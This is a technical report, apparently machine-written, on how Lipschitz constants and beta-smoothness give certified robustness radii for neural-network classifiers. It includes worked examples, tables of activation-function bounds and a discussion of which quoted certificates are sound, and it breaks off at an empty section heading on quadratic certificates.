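# Beta-smoothness and Lipschitz assumptions in local robustness certificates for neural networks

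## Class scores, margins and what a robustness certificate proves

A local robustness certificate proves that a classifier's predicted class for a particular input stays the same under any change to that input smaller than a given distance. Researchers developed these certificates because neural networks often change their answer after an alteration too slight for a person to notice. Many certificates rely on an assumption about how the network's output varies with its input. Lipschitz continuity limits how fast the output can change, and beta-smoothness limits how fast its slope can change.

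### From scores to a prediction

An image classification network takes in a list of pixel values, x, and computes a score for each class i using a score function, Fᵢ(x). It predicts the class with the largest score. Practitioners call these raw scores logits. A softmax function often converts them into probabilities that add up to one, without changing their order.

The margin is the lead of the predicted class c over a rival j:

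mⱼ(x) = F_c(x) − Fⱼ(x).

If a network scores "cat" 9, "dog" 6 and "lorry" 1, it predicts "cat", with a margin of 3 over "dog" and 8 over "lorry". The prediction holds while every margin stays positive, and the decision boundary is the set of inputs where the smallest margin is zero. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Li, Xie and Li (2020), therefore treats certification as a minimization problem, which means finding the lowest value of each margin over all permitted inputs and showing that it is above zero.

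Smoothness assumptions apply to a classifier's scores, which can vary at a bounded rate, and not to its label. The label jumps from one class to another at the decision boundary, so, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*, it cannot vary at a bounded rate unless the classifier gives every input the same label.

A large margin shows that an input is far from the decision boundary only if the margin cannot shrink quickly. Brau and colleagues mapped the margin around one image from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. For ResNet-56, an ordinary image network, the margin fell from 10.2 at the image to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A second network, designed to keep its scores from changing quickly, had a guaranteed radius of about 0.24 around the same image.

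### Adversarial examples

The distance to the boundary became a research subject when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) described and named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took a correctly classified image, picked a wrong label, and looked for the smallest change that would make the network output that label. The exact answer was too hard to compute, so they approximated it with a standard numerical optimizer. For every network and image they tried, they found a misclassified image that was hard to tell from the original.

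Random noise does far less damage than adversarial changes. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, Szegedy and colleagues cut accuracy to zero with adversarial changes of about 0.06 per pixel. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits barely readable, yet 51% of the predictions were still right. A network can therefore pass many tests with noisy inputs and have a decision boundary very close to the original input, in a direction that random noise almost never takes.

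Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a simple explanation for why such directions exist. If a score is a weighted sum of n inputs and the weights have average size a, shifting every input by ε in whichever direction raises the score will raise it by ε·a·n. With 1,000 inputs, an average weight of 0.1 and shifts of 0.01, the score rises by 1. Each input changes only slightly, but the total effect grows with the number of inputs. Their attack based on this idea, the fast gradient sign method, shifts every pixel by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of the slope. With shifts of 0.25 on MNIST, it made one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits.

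Newer and larger models have the same weakness. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) includes an attack that makes a vision-language model identify a military tank as an ambulance. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) reports experiments on open vision-language models in which neither higher image resolution nor a larger language model improved robustness.

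### Norms, perturbation balls and gradients

A norm is a rule for measuring the size of a change δ to the input. Three are common in this field. The ℓ₂ norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the ℓ∞ or max norm is the largest change to any single input, and the ℓ₁ norm is the sum of all the changes, ignoring their signs. The perturbation ball of radius r contains every input within distance r of x:

B(x, r) = {x + δ : ‖δ‖ ≤ r}.

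With two inputs, the ball is a disc under ℓ₂, a square under ℓ∞ and a diamond under ℓ₁, so a radius means little without the norm. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that an ℓ₂ radius of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255 brightness levels (the full range), 100 pixels by 25, or 1,000 pixels by 8.

Each norm has a partner, the dual norm, which measures how much effect a perturbation of size 1 can have. For a list of weights w,

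‖w‖\* = the largest value of w·δ over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ 1.

Under the max norm, ℓ∞, every input may move by 1, so the worst perturbation moves each one according to the sign of its weight, and the total effect is the sum of the absolute weights. The dual of ℓ∞ is therefore ℓ₁, and the calculation by Goodfellow and colleagues is an example of this duality. Under ℓ₁, the worst perturbation changes only the input with the largest absolute weight, so the dual of ℓ₁ is ℓ∞. The ℓ₂ norm is its own dual. In general, ℓₚ pairs with ℓ_q where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

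Dual norms settle the linear case completely. If the margin is w·x + b, it can fall by at most ‖w‖\* per unit of distance, and some direction achieves that rate. The distance to the boundary is then exactly

(w·x + b) / ‖w‖\*.

In *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) derived a guarantee for more general classifiers and showed that it reduces to this exact distance when the classifier is linear.

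In a neural network, the gradient ∇m(x) plays the role that the weights w play in a linear function. It gives the rate at which the margin changes as each input changes, and its norm ‖∇m(x)‖\* is the steepest rate at which the margin can fall as one moves away from x. Unlike w, the gradient varies with x, and the second derivative ∇²m(x) describes how. This is a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the i-th component of the gradient changes as input j changes. Curvature is the size of this matrix. A linear function has zero curvature, so its gradient at one point determines how the margin changes everywhere, whereas in a network it gives only part of that information.

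### Attacks, certificates and estimates

The true distance to the boundary is the size of the smallest δ that brings some margin at x + δ to zero. Computing it exactly is NP-complete for networks built from ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through), so no known method does it efficiently for every such network. In practice, researchers compute upper and lower bounds on it.

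An attack searches for an input with a different prediction. If it finds one, the decision boundary is no farther away than that input, which gives an upper bound on the distance. If it fails, it gives no bound, because a better search might have succeeded. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that the fast gradient sign method prioritises speed over finding a close input. Cohen and colleagues list several defences that withstood the attacks available at the time but were later broken by stronger ones.

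A certified radius r is a lower bound on the distance from an input to the decision boundary, and it comes with a proof that every input closer than r receives the same prediction. If the proof is sound, no future attack can succeed within r. A small certified radius can mean either that the boundary is near or that the proof method is crude. If a certificate reaches 0.3 and an attack succeeds at 0.5, the boundary lies between the two, and whether the prediction is stable at 0.4 remains undecided. In *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024) call the share of correctly classified inputs left undecided in this way the certification gap.

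*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual contest for verification software whose scoring rules reflect the same distinctions. A program earns 10 points for proving a property or finding a valid counterexample, earns nothing for running out of time or answering "unknown", and loses 150 points for a wrong result.

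A third kind of number is an estimate, which is not guaranteed to be a bound. The best-known example is the CLEVER score, which Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, compute by sampling gradients near the input and extrapolating to the steepest. They present it as an estimate of the lower bound. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, replied that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound", because the score can exceed the true distance without any sign that it has. Rounding can cause a similar error even when the radius comes from a proof. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) distinguishes the radius that a theorem guarantees for exact real numbers from the radius that a program computes in finite precision, which may be too large.

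Researchers rate a whole classifier by its certified accuracy at radius r, which is the share of test inputs that it labels correctly and with a certified radius of at least r. Cohen and colleagues measured this on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, using randomized smoothing, which replaces a classifier with its majority vote over noisy copies of the input. Certified accuracy was 49% at an ℓ₂ radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. These certificates hold with high probability, not certainty, because the method estimates the vote by sampling.

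A certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. A network that mistakes a cat for a dog may have a large certified radius around the mistake. Certified accuracy excludes that case by counting only correctly labelled inputs, but the certified ball can still be so large that the right answer changes inside it. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, found this in an MNIST network with a certified accuracy of 87% for changes of up to 0.4 per pixel. They altered digits within that limit to try to make people read them as different digits. The network agreed with the human readers on 60% of the images altered by an automated procedure and on 12% of those the researchers altered by hand. The proof was valid, but the radius was too large for the task, and a larger certified radius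 would have made the problem worse.

### A worked example

A margin with two inputs and two classes is small enough to check by hand:

g(x₁, x₂) = 2 tanh(x₁) + tanh(x₂).

The classifier predicts the first class where the margin g(x₁, x₂) = 2 tanh(x₁) + tanh(x₂) is positive and the second where it is negative. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1 and is steepest at zero. At the input (1, 0.5), the margin is 2 × 0.762 + 0.462 ≈ 1.985 and its gradient is (0.840, 0.786), with a Euclidean norm of 1.151. The nearest point of the decision boundary in the Euclidean norm is the origin, so the true distance is √(1² + 0.5²) ≈ 1.118. In the max norm, the distance is 0.836.

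An attack that starts at (1, 0.5) and moves in a straight line against the gradient there reaches the boundary after a distance of 1.169. An attack that changes only x₁ reaches it after 1.235. Both distances are upper bounds on the minimum distance to the boundary, and the first is close to the true value.

Treating g as linear gives an estimated distance of 1.985 / 1.151 = 1.725, the margin divided by the gradient norm. This is more than 50% larger than the true distance, and a ball of that radius contains many inputs from the other class. The estimate is too large because both tanh curves get steeper on the way to the origin, where the gradient is (2, 1) and its norm is 2.236, almost double the norm at the starting point.

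A certificate therefore needs information about the whole ball, not just the margin and gradient at its centre. A Lipschitz constant limits how fast the margin can fall anywhere in the ball, and beta-smoothness limits how fast the gradient can change there. For either constant and any given network, it must be established separately whether a finite constant exists, whether it is small enough to give a useful radius, and whether anyone can prove its value.

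## Lipschitz constants, gradient norms and the radius they certify

The simplest robustness certificate is the margin divided by a Lipschitz constant, which gives a distance within which the margin cannot reach zero. How good the certificate is depends on which constant is used, because researchers use the term "Lipschitz constant" for several different quantities.

### Global, local and anchored constants

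Take a margin m, a set C of inputs and a norm for measuring perturbations. The Lipschitz constant of m over C is the largest ratio of output change to input change between any two points of C:

L(C) = sup |m(y) − m(z)| / ‖y − z‖, over all y ≠ z in C.

Here sup, the supremum, means the smallest number that none of the ratios exceeds. The constant is global if C contains every possible input, and local if C is a smaller region, usually a perturbation ball. Entesari and colleagues introduced an anchored version, which keeps one of the two points fixed at the input x:

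L(x, C) = sup |m(y) − m(x)| / ‖y − x‖, over all y ≠ x in C.

The anchored constant covers only pairs that include x, the local constant covers all pairs in the region, and the global constant L covers all pairs whatsoever. A larger collection of pairs can only raise the maximum, so

L(x, C) ≤ L(C) ≤ L.

An anchored Lipschitz constant can be much smaller than the global one. For tanh, Entesari and colleagues compare a global constant of 1 with an anchored constant of less than 0.582 at x = 2. The curve is steep only near zero, so any interval that runs from 2 through the steep part also includes a flat part, which lowers the average slope.

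Papers differ in what they mean by a "local" Lipschitz constant. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (2021) uses the term for a constant with one point held fixed, which this report calls the anchored constant. The two constants differ even for a single ReLU. With the anchor at −1 and inputs between −1 and 1, the output rises from 0 to 1 over a distance of 2, so the anchored constant is 0.5. If both points can move within the same interval, the constant is 1.

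Brau and colleagues note that every feed-forward network built from standard layers has a finite global Lipschitz constant, except networks with attention layers, which transformers use to weigh parts of an input against each other. Training leaves the network with some constant, but finding its value takes further work.

### The constant is the steepest gradient

For a differentiable margin, there is no need to compare pairs of points. Over an open convex region (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points), the Lipschitz constant equals the largest gradient norm in the region:

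L(C) = sup ‖∇m(z)‖\*, over all z in C.

*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) lists the Euclidean case among the field's basic results. The proof consists of two inequalities.

To show that L(C) is no larger than the steepest gradient, take two points y and z in C and walk from z to y in a straight line. At the fraction t of the way, the margin changes at the rate ∇m(z + t(y − z))·(y − z). By the definition of the dual norm, this rate is at most the gradient norm at that point times ‖y − z‖. Adding up the changes along the walk gives

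|m(y) − m(z)| ≤ ∫₀¹ ‖∇m(z + t(y − z))‖\* dt · ‖y − z‖ ≤ sup ‖∇m‖\* · ‖y − z‖.

To show that L(C) is no smaller, we pick any point z in C and a direction v of length 1 for which ∇m(z)·v = ‖∇m(z)‖\*. A short step of length t in that direction changes the margin by about t‖∇m(z)‖\*, so the ratio of output change to input change approaches ‖∇m(z)‖\* as t shrinks. L(C) must therefore be at least ‖∇m(z)‖\* for every z in C, which completes the proof.

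Convexity matters because the straight line between any two points has to stay inside the region. A function that equals 0 on one disc and 1 on another, separate disc has zero gradient on both discs, yet its Lipschitz constant over them is positive. Perturbation balls are convex, and so is the part of a ball in which every pixel stays within its permitted range. Hein and Andriushchenko point out that one can therefore take the maximum gradient norm over only the valid images in the ball, which may give a smaller constant.

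In the worked example, the margin g(x₁, x₂) = 2 tanh(x₁) + tanh(x₂) has the gradient (2(1 − tanh² x₁), 1 − tanh² x₂). Both components are largest at the origin, where the gradient is (2, 1), so the global Lipschitz constant is √5 ≈ 2.236 for Euclidean perturbations. It is 3 for perturbations in the max norm, whose dual is the ℓ₁ norm.

### ReLU networks

The score functions of a ReLU network are piecewise linear, and they have no gradient on the creases where the pieces meet. In *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, Jordan and Dimakis (2020) proved a version of the identity for such functions by replacing the gradient with Clarke's generalized Jacobian. At each point, this is the set of all limits of gradients from nearby points where the gradient exists, together with all weighted averages of those limits. For a single ReLU at zero, the set contains every slope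 from 0 to 1. The Lipschitz constant is then the largest norm of any member of these sets across the region.

*LipBaB* (2021) explains that, to find the local Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network, it is enough to consider points where an ordinary gradient exists. Where linear pieces meet, each generalized gradient is a weighted average of the gradients of those pieces, and a weighted average of vectors cannot have a larger norm than the largest of them. The local constant over a ball is therefore the largest dual norm among the gradients of the linear pieces that intersect the ball's interior.

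Software can still compute the wrong gradient where a ReLU's input is zero. Jordan and Dimakis give the example 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which equals x everywhere and so has slope 1. PyTorch, a programming library, sets the slope of ReLU at zero to 0 and therefore computes a slope of 2 at x = 0. A search for the steepest gradient that included this point would return a Lipschitz constant twice as large as the true one. Jordan and Dimakis also proved that such errors can occur only for a set of weights that a random choice has zero probability of hitting.

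*Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (2022) notes that local Lipschitz constants can be computed exactly only for very small networks, so larger ones require methods that prove an upper bound.

### From a constant to a certified radius

Suppose the network predicts class c at x. For a rival class j, write Lⱼ(R) for the Lipschitz constant of the margin mⱼ over the ball B(x, R). For every perturbation δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ R,

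mⱼ(x + δ) ≥ mⱼ(x) − Lⱼ(R)‖δ‖.

Weng and colleagues picture this as a double cone. The graph of the margin passes through the cone's tip at x and cannot leave the space between two lines with slopes Lⱼ and −Lⱼ. The falling line reaches zero at the distance mⱼ(x)/Lⱼ(R), so the margin is positive at any smaller distance. The prediction survives only if the network keeps c ahead of every rival, which gives the radius

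r = min over j ≠ c of mⱼ(x) / Lⱼ(R).

A rival with a larger margin can set this radius if its Lipschitz constant is large enough. In the earlier example of a cat picture, the margins are 3 over "dog" and 8 over "lorry". If their Lipschitz constants are 2 and 10, the quotients are 1.5 and 0.8, so "lorry" sets the radius.

Hein and Andriushchenko use the Lipschitz constant of each margin F_c − Fⱼ rather than the separate constants of its two scores. The margin's gradient is ∇F_c − ∇Fⱼ, whose norm is at most ‖∇F_c‖\* + ‖∇Fⱼ‖\*, so the margin has a small constant whenever both scores do. The norm can be far smaller than this bound because changes shared by the two scores cancel out, so a margin can have a small constant even when its scores have large ones.

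### A constant that depends on the radius

The formula for r is partly circular. We use it to find how large a ball we can certify, but its denominator, Lⱼ(R), is the steepest gradient within a ball of radius R. If the quotient is larger than R, it covers inputs outside that ball, where the gradient may be steeper than Lⱼ(R).

Hein and Andriushchenko resolve this by capping the quotient at R and then choosing the best R:

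r = max over R > 0 of min { R, min over j ≠ c of mⱼ(x) / Lⱼ(R) }.

Any fixed R gives a sound certificate, because the gradient bound holds throughout the ball and the cap keeps the certified radius within it. A larger R raises the cap but can only lower the quotient, since a larger ball may contain larger gradients. The best R makes the cap equal to the quotient, and Hein and Andriushchenko find it by binary search.

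The worked example shows why the cap is necessary. The margin at (1, 0.5) is 1.985. Within a Euclidean ball of radius 0.3, the largest gradient norm is 1.510, so the quotient is 1.315. This is larger than the true distance to the boundary, 1.118, but the cap reduces the certificate to 0.3. With R = 1.2, the ball contains the origin, the constant is 2.236 and the certificate is 0.888. The quotient equals R at R ≈ 0.909, where the constant is 2.183. This is the largest radius that the local constant can certify, about 19% short of the true distance.

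A global constant holds on every ball, so one calculation serves all inputs, with no search and no cap. Hein and Andriushchenko expected it to certify much less than a local constant. They reasoned that an ideal robust classifier has almost constant scores over large regions and changes sharply between them, so the sharp transitions would determine the global constant even for inputs far from them. They tested this on networks with one hidden layer. On MNIST, the radius from their global bound was on average 69% of the radius from their local bound after training without regularization (extra measures to limit overfitting). On CIFAR-10, it was 22%, falling to 13% with dropout, a form of regularization that switches off random units during training.

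These percentages compare two computed upper bounds, so they mix the benefit of using a local constant with the looseness of each bound. In *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) separated the two effects for a small convolutional network with no special training. They estimated that the true global constant gave 39.9 times the radius that their computed bound on it did. Using the true local constant increased the radius by a further factor of only 1.13, and the smallest adversarial change they found was 1.82 times larger again. These factors are approximate because they estimated the true constants from the largest gradients they could find. For that network, most of the lost radius came from the loose bound on the global constant, and very little came from using a global constant instead of a local one.

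### When only the constant of the whole score vector is known

Many methods bound the network as a whole and not each margin separately. They supply a constant L_F for the full list of scores, F = (F₁, …, F_K), such that

‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖₂ ≤ L_F‖δ‖₂.

The margin is the difference between two entries of this list, or F·(e_c − eⱼ), where e_c is the vector with 1 in position c and 0 elsewhere. The vector e_c − eⱼ contains one 1 and one −1, so its Euclidean length is √2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which says that a dot product is never larger than the product of the two lengths,

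|mⱼ(x + δ) − mⱼ(x)| ≤ √2 · L_F‖δ‖₂.

The margin therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most √2 L_F. If m is the smallest margin, the certified radius is m/(√2 L_F), which is the form Tsuzuku and colleagues give.

When inputs and scores are measured in the same ℓₚ norm, Luo and colleagues derive the factor 2^(1−1/p), which is 1 for ℓ₁, √2 for ℓ₂ and 2 for the max norm. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) gives the same result. For the max norm, the certified radius is half the margin divided by the Lipschitz constant.

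The factor is also 2 in the Euclidean norm if each score is bounded separately with constant L. The predicted class's score could then fall by L per unit of distance while a rival's rises by L. A joint constant L_F for the score vector rules this out, because the squares of the two changes must sum to at most (L_F‖δ‖)². In the worst case, each score changes by L_F/√2 per unit of distance, so the margin shrinks by √2 L_F. *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (2019) applies the factor of 2 to an earlier design that uses a separate network with constant 1 for each class. To certify a radius ε, that design needs a margin above 2ε, whereas a single network with constant 1 for all the scores needs only √2 ε.

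The factor √2 is tight, meaning no smaller factor works for every score function with the same L_F. A classifier with a scalar input x and two scores, x/√2 and −x/√2, shows this. The score vector moves exactly as far as the input, so L_F = 1. The margin m is √2 x, so the certificate m/√2 equals x, which is the true distance to the decision boundary at zero.

For a particular network, the same certificate can be far too small. The worked example fixes only the margin g, which different pairs of scores can produce. If the scores are g/2 and −g/2, then L_F = √5/√2 and the certificate is 0.888, the same as from the margin's own constant. If the scores are g and 0, then L_F = √5 and the certificate drops to 0.628, even though the margin and decision boundary are the same. In general, adding the same function to every score leaves all the margins unchanged but can make L_F arbitrarily large.

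Tsuzuku and colleagues also describe an intermediate option for networks whose last layer is linear. If w_c and wⱼ are the last layer's weights for the two classes, and L_sub is a Lipschitz constant for everything before that layer, the margin has a Lipschitz constant of at most L_sub‖w_c − wⱼ‖₂. This bound is tighter when similar classes have similar weights, and it is never larger than √2 L_sub‖W‖₂, where ‖W‖₂ is the spectral norm of the last layer's whole weight matrix.

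Even the margin's own Lipschitz constant gives the exact distance to the decision boundary only in special cases, such as linear classifiers. Brau and colleagues describe another case, signed-distance classifiers, whose margin equals the distance to the boundary and has a gradient of norm 1 around it. For other classifiers, the certified radius is calculated as if the margin fell at its steepest rate all the way from x, so it is smaller than the true distance when the margin falls more slowly.

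### Why the gradient at the input is not enough

The gradient at x takes only one backward pass to compute, but dividing the margin by its norm ‖∇m(x)‖\*, as in the earlier estimate that treats the margin as linear, does not give a sound certificate. Entesari and colleagues prove that the gradient norm at x is no larger than even the anchored constant. The resulting radius is therefore at least as large as the sound certificate and may exceed the true distance to the decision boundary.

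In the worked example, the results for the input (1, 0.5) in the Euclidean norm are as follows. The true distance is 1.118.

| Denominator | Value | Margin divided by it | Sound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm at the input | 1.151 | 1.725 | No |
| Anchored constant, all inputs | 1.884 | 1.054 | Yes |
| Local constant, ball of radius 0.909 | 2.183 | 0.909 | Yes |
| Global constant | 2.236 | 0.888 | Yes |

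The input (−0.1, −0.05) is a counterexample to the radius of 1.725. It lies 1.230 away from (1, 0.5), and its margin is negative.

The anchored constant does best because a certificate only compares x with other points, so pairs that leave out x are irrelevant. It is the steepest average slope along any straight line from x, so it accounts for the gentle start of the descent, but no formula in terms of gradients at single points gives its value. Over the ball of radius 1.118, the anchored constant in this example is 1.776 and the quotient is exactly the true distance, but computing the constant that precisely would amount to locating the boundary.

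The error from using the gradient at the input has no upper limit. For a margin of tanh(x) at x = 2, the boundary is 2 away, but the slope is 0.071, so dividing the margin by the slope gives 13.6. At x = 5, the boundary is 5 away and the quotient is about 5,500. The flatter the margin is around the input, the more robust the classifier appears, even if the margin drops steeply a little farther on. For this reason, Tsuzuku and colleagues warn that gradient size at a data point gives a false sense of security. Sampling gradients at many points near x raises the estimate of L, but without a further argument the largest sample is only a lower bound on L.

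Dividing the margin at x by its gradient norm there gives a sound radius if the margin never falls below its tangent plane at x, as with any convex function. In the example, the margin curves downward on the way to the origin and drops below the plane. A certificate that uses the gradient at x therefore needs a limit on how far the margin can fall below its tangent plane.

### Multiplying the scores

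Multiplying every score by a positive number k leaves the largest score in first place, so the classifier makes the same predictions and has the same decision boundary. Every margin becomes k times as large, and so do every gradient and every Lipschitz constant. The factor cancels in the certificate:

km / (kL) = m / L.

In the worked example, multiplying the scores by 10 gives a margin of 19.85 and a global constant of 22.36, while dividing the original scores by 2.236 gives a constant of exactly 1. The certified radius remains 0.888 in both cases. Rescaling can turn any network with a finite positive constant into a "1-Lipschitz network" without making it more robust. A Lipschitz constant is therefore uninformative about robustness unless the margin is also given. At the extreme, a network that gives every input the same scores has a constant of zero. No perturbation can change its prediction,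 but it cannot distinguish between inputs. Tsuzuku and colleagues note that training for an extremely large certified radius makes such constant functions optimal.

The cancellation works only if the margin and the constant refer to the same scores. A softmax is not a multiplication, so converting logits to probabilities can change the certificate without changing any prediction. In the example, the difference between the two probabilities is tanh(g/2), which is 0.758 at the input and has a global Lipschitz constant of 1.118, so the certified radius falls from 0.888 to 0.678. Tsuzuku and colleagues therefore leave out the softmax and compute the certificate from the logits.

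A fixed constant is riskier when the scores can be adjusted. *GREAT Score* (Li, Chen and Ho, 2023) multiplies the gap between the two largest probabilities by √(π/2) ≈ 1.253 and presents the result as a certified radius. This implicitly assumes that the gap's Lipschitz constant is at most 0.798. The paper also calibrates the score by adjusting the temperature, which divides the logits before the softmax. Lowering the temperature widens the gap without moving the decision boundary. For the worked example, the formula gives 0.951 at a temperature of 1 and 1.207 at a temperature of 0.5, the second of which exceeds the true distance of 1.118. The same change in temperature doubles the gap's actual Lipschitz constant from 1.118 to 2.236, but the formula's constant stays fixed.

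## Beta-smoothness and the radius it certifies

Beta-smoothness limits how quickly the margin can get steeper away from the input. The gradient at the input gives no sound radius by itself, but it can be used in a certificate when combined with this limit.

### A limit on how fast the gradient changes

A margin m is β-smooth over a region C if, for all points y and z in C,

‖∇m(y) − ∇m(z)‖\* ≤ β‖y − z‖.

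The number β is a Lipschitz constant for the margin's gradient rather than for the margin itself. Like L, it can be global, local to a ball, or anchored at the input x. The definition also applies to a single score. If two scores are each β-smooth, their difference is at worst 2β-smooth, and may be much smoother because any curvature they share cancels.

Let g be the gradient ∇m(x) at the input and ‖g‖ its dual norm. We now write m instead of g for the margin of the worked example, 2 tanh(x₁) + tanh(x₂).

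If the margin m is twice differentiable on an open convex region, the smallest valid β is the supremum of the norm of the Hessian ∇²m over that region. The proof is the same as the one showing that L is the supremum of the gradient norm, applied to ∇m instead of m. For Euclidean perturbations, the norm of ∇²m is the spectral norm, which for a symmetric matrix is the largest absolute value of an eigenvalue. For a general norm, it is the maximum of ‖∇²m·v‖\* over all v with ‖v‖ ≤ 1.

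In the worked example, ∇²m has the second derivatives of 2 tanh(x₁) and tanh(x₂) on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The second derivative of tanh never exceeds 0.770 in absolute value, so β = 2 × 0.770 = 1.540 for Euclidean perturbations. For max-norm perturbations, the bounds on the two diagonal entries add up, so β = 2.309.

The definition also covers functions that lack a second derivative at some points. Entesari and colleagues give the example of the exponential linear unit (ELU), which equals z for positive z and α(eᶻ − 1) for negative z. With α = 1, the usual setting, its second derivative does not exist at zero, but its slope changes at a bounded rate. They write the formula with a general α, but with any value other than 1 the slope jumps at zero from α to 1, so no finite β exists.

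### Other things called smooth

In optimization theory, "smooth" usually describes the training loss as a function of the network's weights, with the data held fixed. *Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training* (Kanai, Yamada et al., 2021) explains why this matters: if the gradient with respect to the weights changes at a bounded rate, gradient descent with a suitable step size converges to a point where that gradient is zero. Smoothness in the weights does not bound how a trained network responds to a changed image.

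One assumption in their paper could mislead readers looking for β. It describes the loss as smooth "with respect to x", the input, but its constant limits how much the gradient with respect to the *weights* changes when the input changes. A certificate needs a limit on how much the gradient with respect to the input changes. The two kinds of smoothness can conflict. According to Kanai and colleagues' analysis, flattening the loss with respect to the input tends to make its gradient with respect to the weights change faster during adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked inputs.

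Smoothness of the loss in the input is closer to what a certificate needs, but its constant cannot replace β in a formula about the margin. With two classes, the cross-entropy loss for a correctly classified input with margin m is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ). A linear margin w·x has β = 0, but its loss has a second derivative of up to ‖w‖²/4. The loss can also be less curved than the margin. At m = 10, the first and second derivatives of the loss with respect to m are both about 0.00005 in magnitude, so the loss looks almost flat there even if the margin is sharply curved.

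Randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over noisy copies of the input, does not require the original network to be smooth, but it produces a smooth averaged function. Singla and Feizi (2020) prove in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* that averaging a two-class decision, coded as 0 or 1, over Gaussian noise with standard deviation s gives a β-smooth function with β at most 1/s². With s = 0.5, for instance, β is at most 4. The bound applies only to the averaged function, and the original classifier can be a ReLU network or any other function with sudden jumps.

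### Smooth but not Lipschitz, Lipschitz but not smooth

Neither β-smoothness nor Lipschitz continuity implies the other. The function x² has slope 2x, which changes at the constant rate 2, so β = 2. But its slope grows without limit, so it has no global Lipschitz constant. The function |x| has L = 1 because its slope is −1 for negative x and 1 for positive x, but it has no finite β because the slope jumps at zero.

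Bounded functions are an exception. Suppose a class probability, which always lies between 0 and 1, is β-smooth over all inputs and has gradient norm s at some point. The probability must rise by at least s²/β between the point s/β away against the gradient and the point s/β away along it. It cannot rise by more than 1, so s is at most √β. This holds at every point, so the probability is globally Lipschitz with constant at most √β. The argument does not apply to logits, because their values have no such limits.

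Over a ball, smoothness always gives a Lipschitz constant. No point of the ball B(x, r) is more than r away from x, so the gradient norm there is at most ‖g‖ + βr, and

L(B(x, r)) ≤ ‖g‖ + βr.

This already gives a certified radius, the r that solves r = margin / (‖g‖ + βr). In the worked example that radius is 0.822, smaller than the 0.888 from the global Lipschitz constant. The calculation is conservative because it assumes the margin falls at the steepest possible rate from the center of the ball outward, but β-smoothness allows that rate only at the edge.

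### Activation functions

A network's β depends first on its activation functions. Singla and Feizi use calculus to derive the largest second derivatives of tanh, the sigmoid and softplus. The same method works for GELU, which multiplies z by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. GELU's second derivative, (2 − z²) times the standard normal density at z, is largest in absolute value at z = 0.

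| Activation | Steepest slope | Largest second derivative (absolute value) |
|---|---|---|
| tanh | 1 | 4/(3√3) ≈ 0.770 |
| Sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) | 0.25 | 1/(6√3) ≈ 0.096 |
| GELU | 1.129 | 2/√(2π) ≈ 0.798 |
| Softplus with sharpness b, log(1 + e^(bz))/b | 1 | b/4 |
| ReLU | 1 | no finite bound |

These figures can't be used to rank the activations by robustness. Tanh is a rescaled sigmoid, with tanh(z) = 2·sigmoid(2z) − 1. Doubling the input multiplies the second derivative by four and doubling the output multiplies it by two, which raises the bound from 0.096 to 0.770. In a network, the weights do this rescaling. A unit that contributes v·σ(w·x) to the margin, where σ is the activation, adds at most |v|·‖w‖₂² times the activation's bound to the Euclidean β. The norm of the incoming weights is squared here, but not in a Lipschitz constant. In deeper networks, the bound also depends on the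 slopes of the layers.

As b grows, softplus approaches ReLU, but the bound on its second derivative increases in proportion to b, without limit. The two curves are farthest apart at zero, where the gap is log(2)/b. Raising b from 10 to 100 shrinks this gap from 0.069 to 0.007 and raises the maximum second derivative from 2.5 to 25.

ReLU has no finite β. Its slope rises from 0 at −h to 1 at h, so β would have to be at least 1/(2h) for every positive h, and 1/(2h) grows without bound as h shrinks. A ReLU network therefore has no finite β on any region where the gradient of its margin jumps.

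A ReLU network is linear away from its creases, so a program that computes its second derivative at an input returns zero. That zero is not a valid β, because the gradient jumps at the creases. For example, the margin 1 − 10·ReLU(x − 0.05) has zero gradient and zero second derivative at x = 0. Taking β = 0 there would certify the prediction at any distance, but the decision boundary is at x = 0.15.

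Singla and Feizi therefore state that their main method does not apply to ReLU networks. For two-layer ReLU networks, they offer a substitute that does not require β. If a unit's input z stays between d < 0 and u > 0 throughout a ball, its output is never below the parabola z(z − d)/(u − d), and a similar parabola bounds it from above. Summing these bounds, weighted by the output weights, gives a quadratic lower bound on the margin. This bound holds only in the ball used to compute d and u, so they have to search for a radius consistent with that ball.

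### The quadratic certificate

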